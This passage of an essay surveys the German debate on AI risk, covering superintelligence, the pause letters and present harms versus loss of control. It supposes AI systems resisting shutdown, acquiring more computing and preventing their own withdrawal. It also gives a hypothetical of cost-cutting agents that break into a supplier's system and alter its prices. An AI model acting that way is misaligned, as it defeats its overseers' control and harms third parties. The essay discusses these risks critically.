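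The more dramatic part of the letter rests on an argument about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The British mathematician I. J. Good put forward an early version in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument is that designing AI is itself an intellectual task, so a sufficiently good AI could design a better one. How fast this would go depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find. If the first doubling of ability takes twelve months and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into two years. Limits on chips and electricity would end this process earlier, but people would still have very little time to react. If each doubling instead takes twice as long because the easy ideas are gone, progress slows down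 even with no human involved.

A fast and capable machine would be harmless if it had the right goals, but Bostrom argues that intelligence does not guarantee this. He also argues that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A system meant to cure cancer and one meant to win at chess would both do better if nobody switched them off and if they had more computers. Such a system could resist its operators without hating them or feeling anything. Alignment researchers, who try to give AI the goals its makers intend, have methods that help, but none that works reliably.

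This argument was part of the German debate well before ChatGPT. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion paper that Adriano Mannino, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and four colleagues published in November 2015, covered both unemployment and superintelligence. It argued that some risks deserve very serious attention even if they are improbable. Weighted by probability, a one-in-a-thousand chance that eight billion people die corresponds to eight million expected deaths, far more than are expected from most dangers that governments spend money on.

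The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand probability, because there are no observed cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to estimate it. If the assumed catastrophe is large enough, almost any invented probability produces an alarming result. Scobel doubts whether probability models can do justice to a complex world, and his doubts would apply both to this estimate and to any confident claim that the risk is practically zero.

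In 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 call for a six-month pause with a statement on superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists the dangers the statement names, from economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The Center for AI Safety counted 50,000 signatures and called it a demand for a moratorium. According to The Decoder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a moratorium in the usual sense. Such a requirement would apply until developers could meet it, whereas the pause would have ended after six months regardless of progress.

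### Which danger comes first

Urs Gasser, who works on the governance of digital technologies at the Technical University of Munich, rejected the 2023 letter within days. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he argues that it draws attention away from important questions. He favours a kind of technical inspection agency for AI, like those that regularly inspect cars in Germany.

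People who put present harms first can make a good case. A court can hear a patient who received a wrong diagnosis, and an inspector can test the program that produced it, but nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist. Talk of future superintelligence may also benefit the companies, since it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from what they are liable for today. Inge Hüsgen, reporting on a Nuremberg symposium in October 2026 in an article also titled *Künstliche Intelligenz*, suspects that large technology companies call for regulation for strategic reasons rather than out of altruism.

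Those who worry most about losing control can accept all of this, because their argument is about timing. A hospital can withdraw a biased program after the first complaints, and the manufacturer can learn from them. If a system can prevent its own withdrawal, there may be no second attempt, so the methods for controlling it have to exist before the system does. This argument is much stronger if such systems are possible within a decade or so than if they are a century away. Much of the dispute is about how soon they might be possible, and an inspection agency with enough experts could be useful to both sides.

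German researchers discussed when superintelligence might arrive at a briefing on 1 December 2023, documented in Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023). The panel consisted of the media ethicist Jessica Heesen and the AI researchers Holger Hoos, Marcus Liwicki and Kristian Kersting. Kersting's joke about ChatGPT and the birthday candle suggests how far off superintelligence could seem then, before AI agents worked on their own for days. The speakers at the organisers' August 2026 briefing on the future of language models, documented in Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), included Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI, and Jonas Geiping, whose research group has "safety" in its name.

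One sceptic, Christoph von der Malsburg, said in a September 2026 interview with Humanistischer Pressedienst that present AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands. On this view, the danger comes from the people who use it, since the machine does not set its own goals.

A tool without goals of its own can still do things its users never asked for. Hüsgen notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that AI models carrying out everyday tasks find methods that cross legal and moral limits. For example, a company might tell several hundred AI agents to cut its costs. One of them might discover that a supplier's computer is badly protected and pass the password on, and soon many of them could be changing prices in the supplier's records. Von der Malsburg could still say that the agents lacked goals of their own, because people set the task, but the supplier would still be harmed.

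A case like this would be most relevant to Scobel's theme of complexity, because testing one agent alone would not reveal what hundreds would do once they could exchange messages. It would also be both an ordinary harm and a partial loss of control, which makes it hard to separate the two camps.

As far as his published work shows, Scobel has not ranked the two dangers. The subjects he chooses for his programmes, such as medicine, public knowledge and the ethics of algorithms, are closer to the concerns of people who start with present harms, though this choice does not establish his position. His idea of complexity also gives him a reason to take the others seriously. If nobody can have an overview of the world, people should not be too confident of keeping an overview of thousands of AI agents.

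He has been clearer about responsibility. He thinks engineers are responsible to society and nature as well as to their profession. Competition makes that responsibility hard to meet. If one company delays its next model to make it safer, its rivals can use the time to overtake it, and dangerous abilities may arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The 2023 letter tried to avoid this by calling for every laboratory to stop at the same time.

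Scobel sees a similar gap between knowing and doing in the way people treat the environment. Managers at an AI company may know that a slower pace would be safer and still not dare to slow down alone. A law that also bound their competitors would remove that excuse, though only for the companies it covers.
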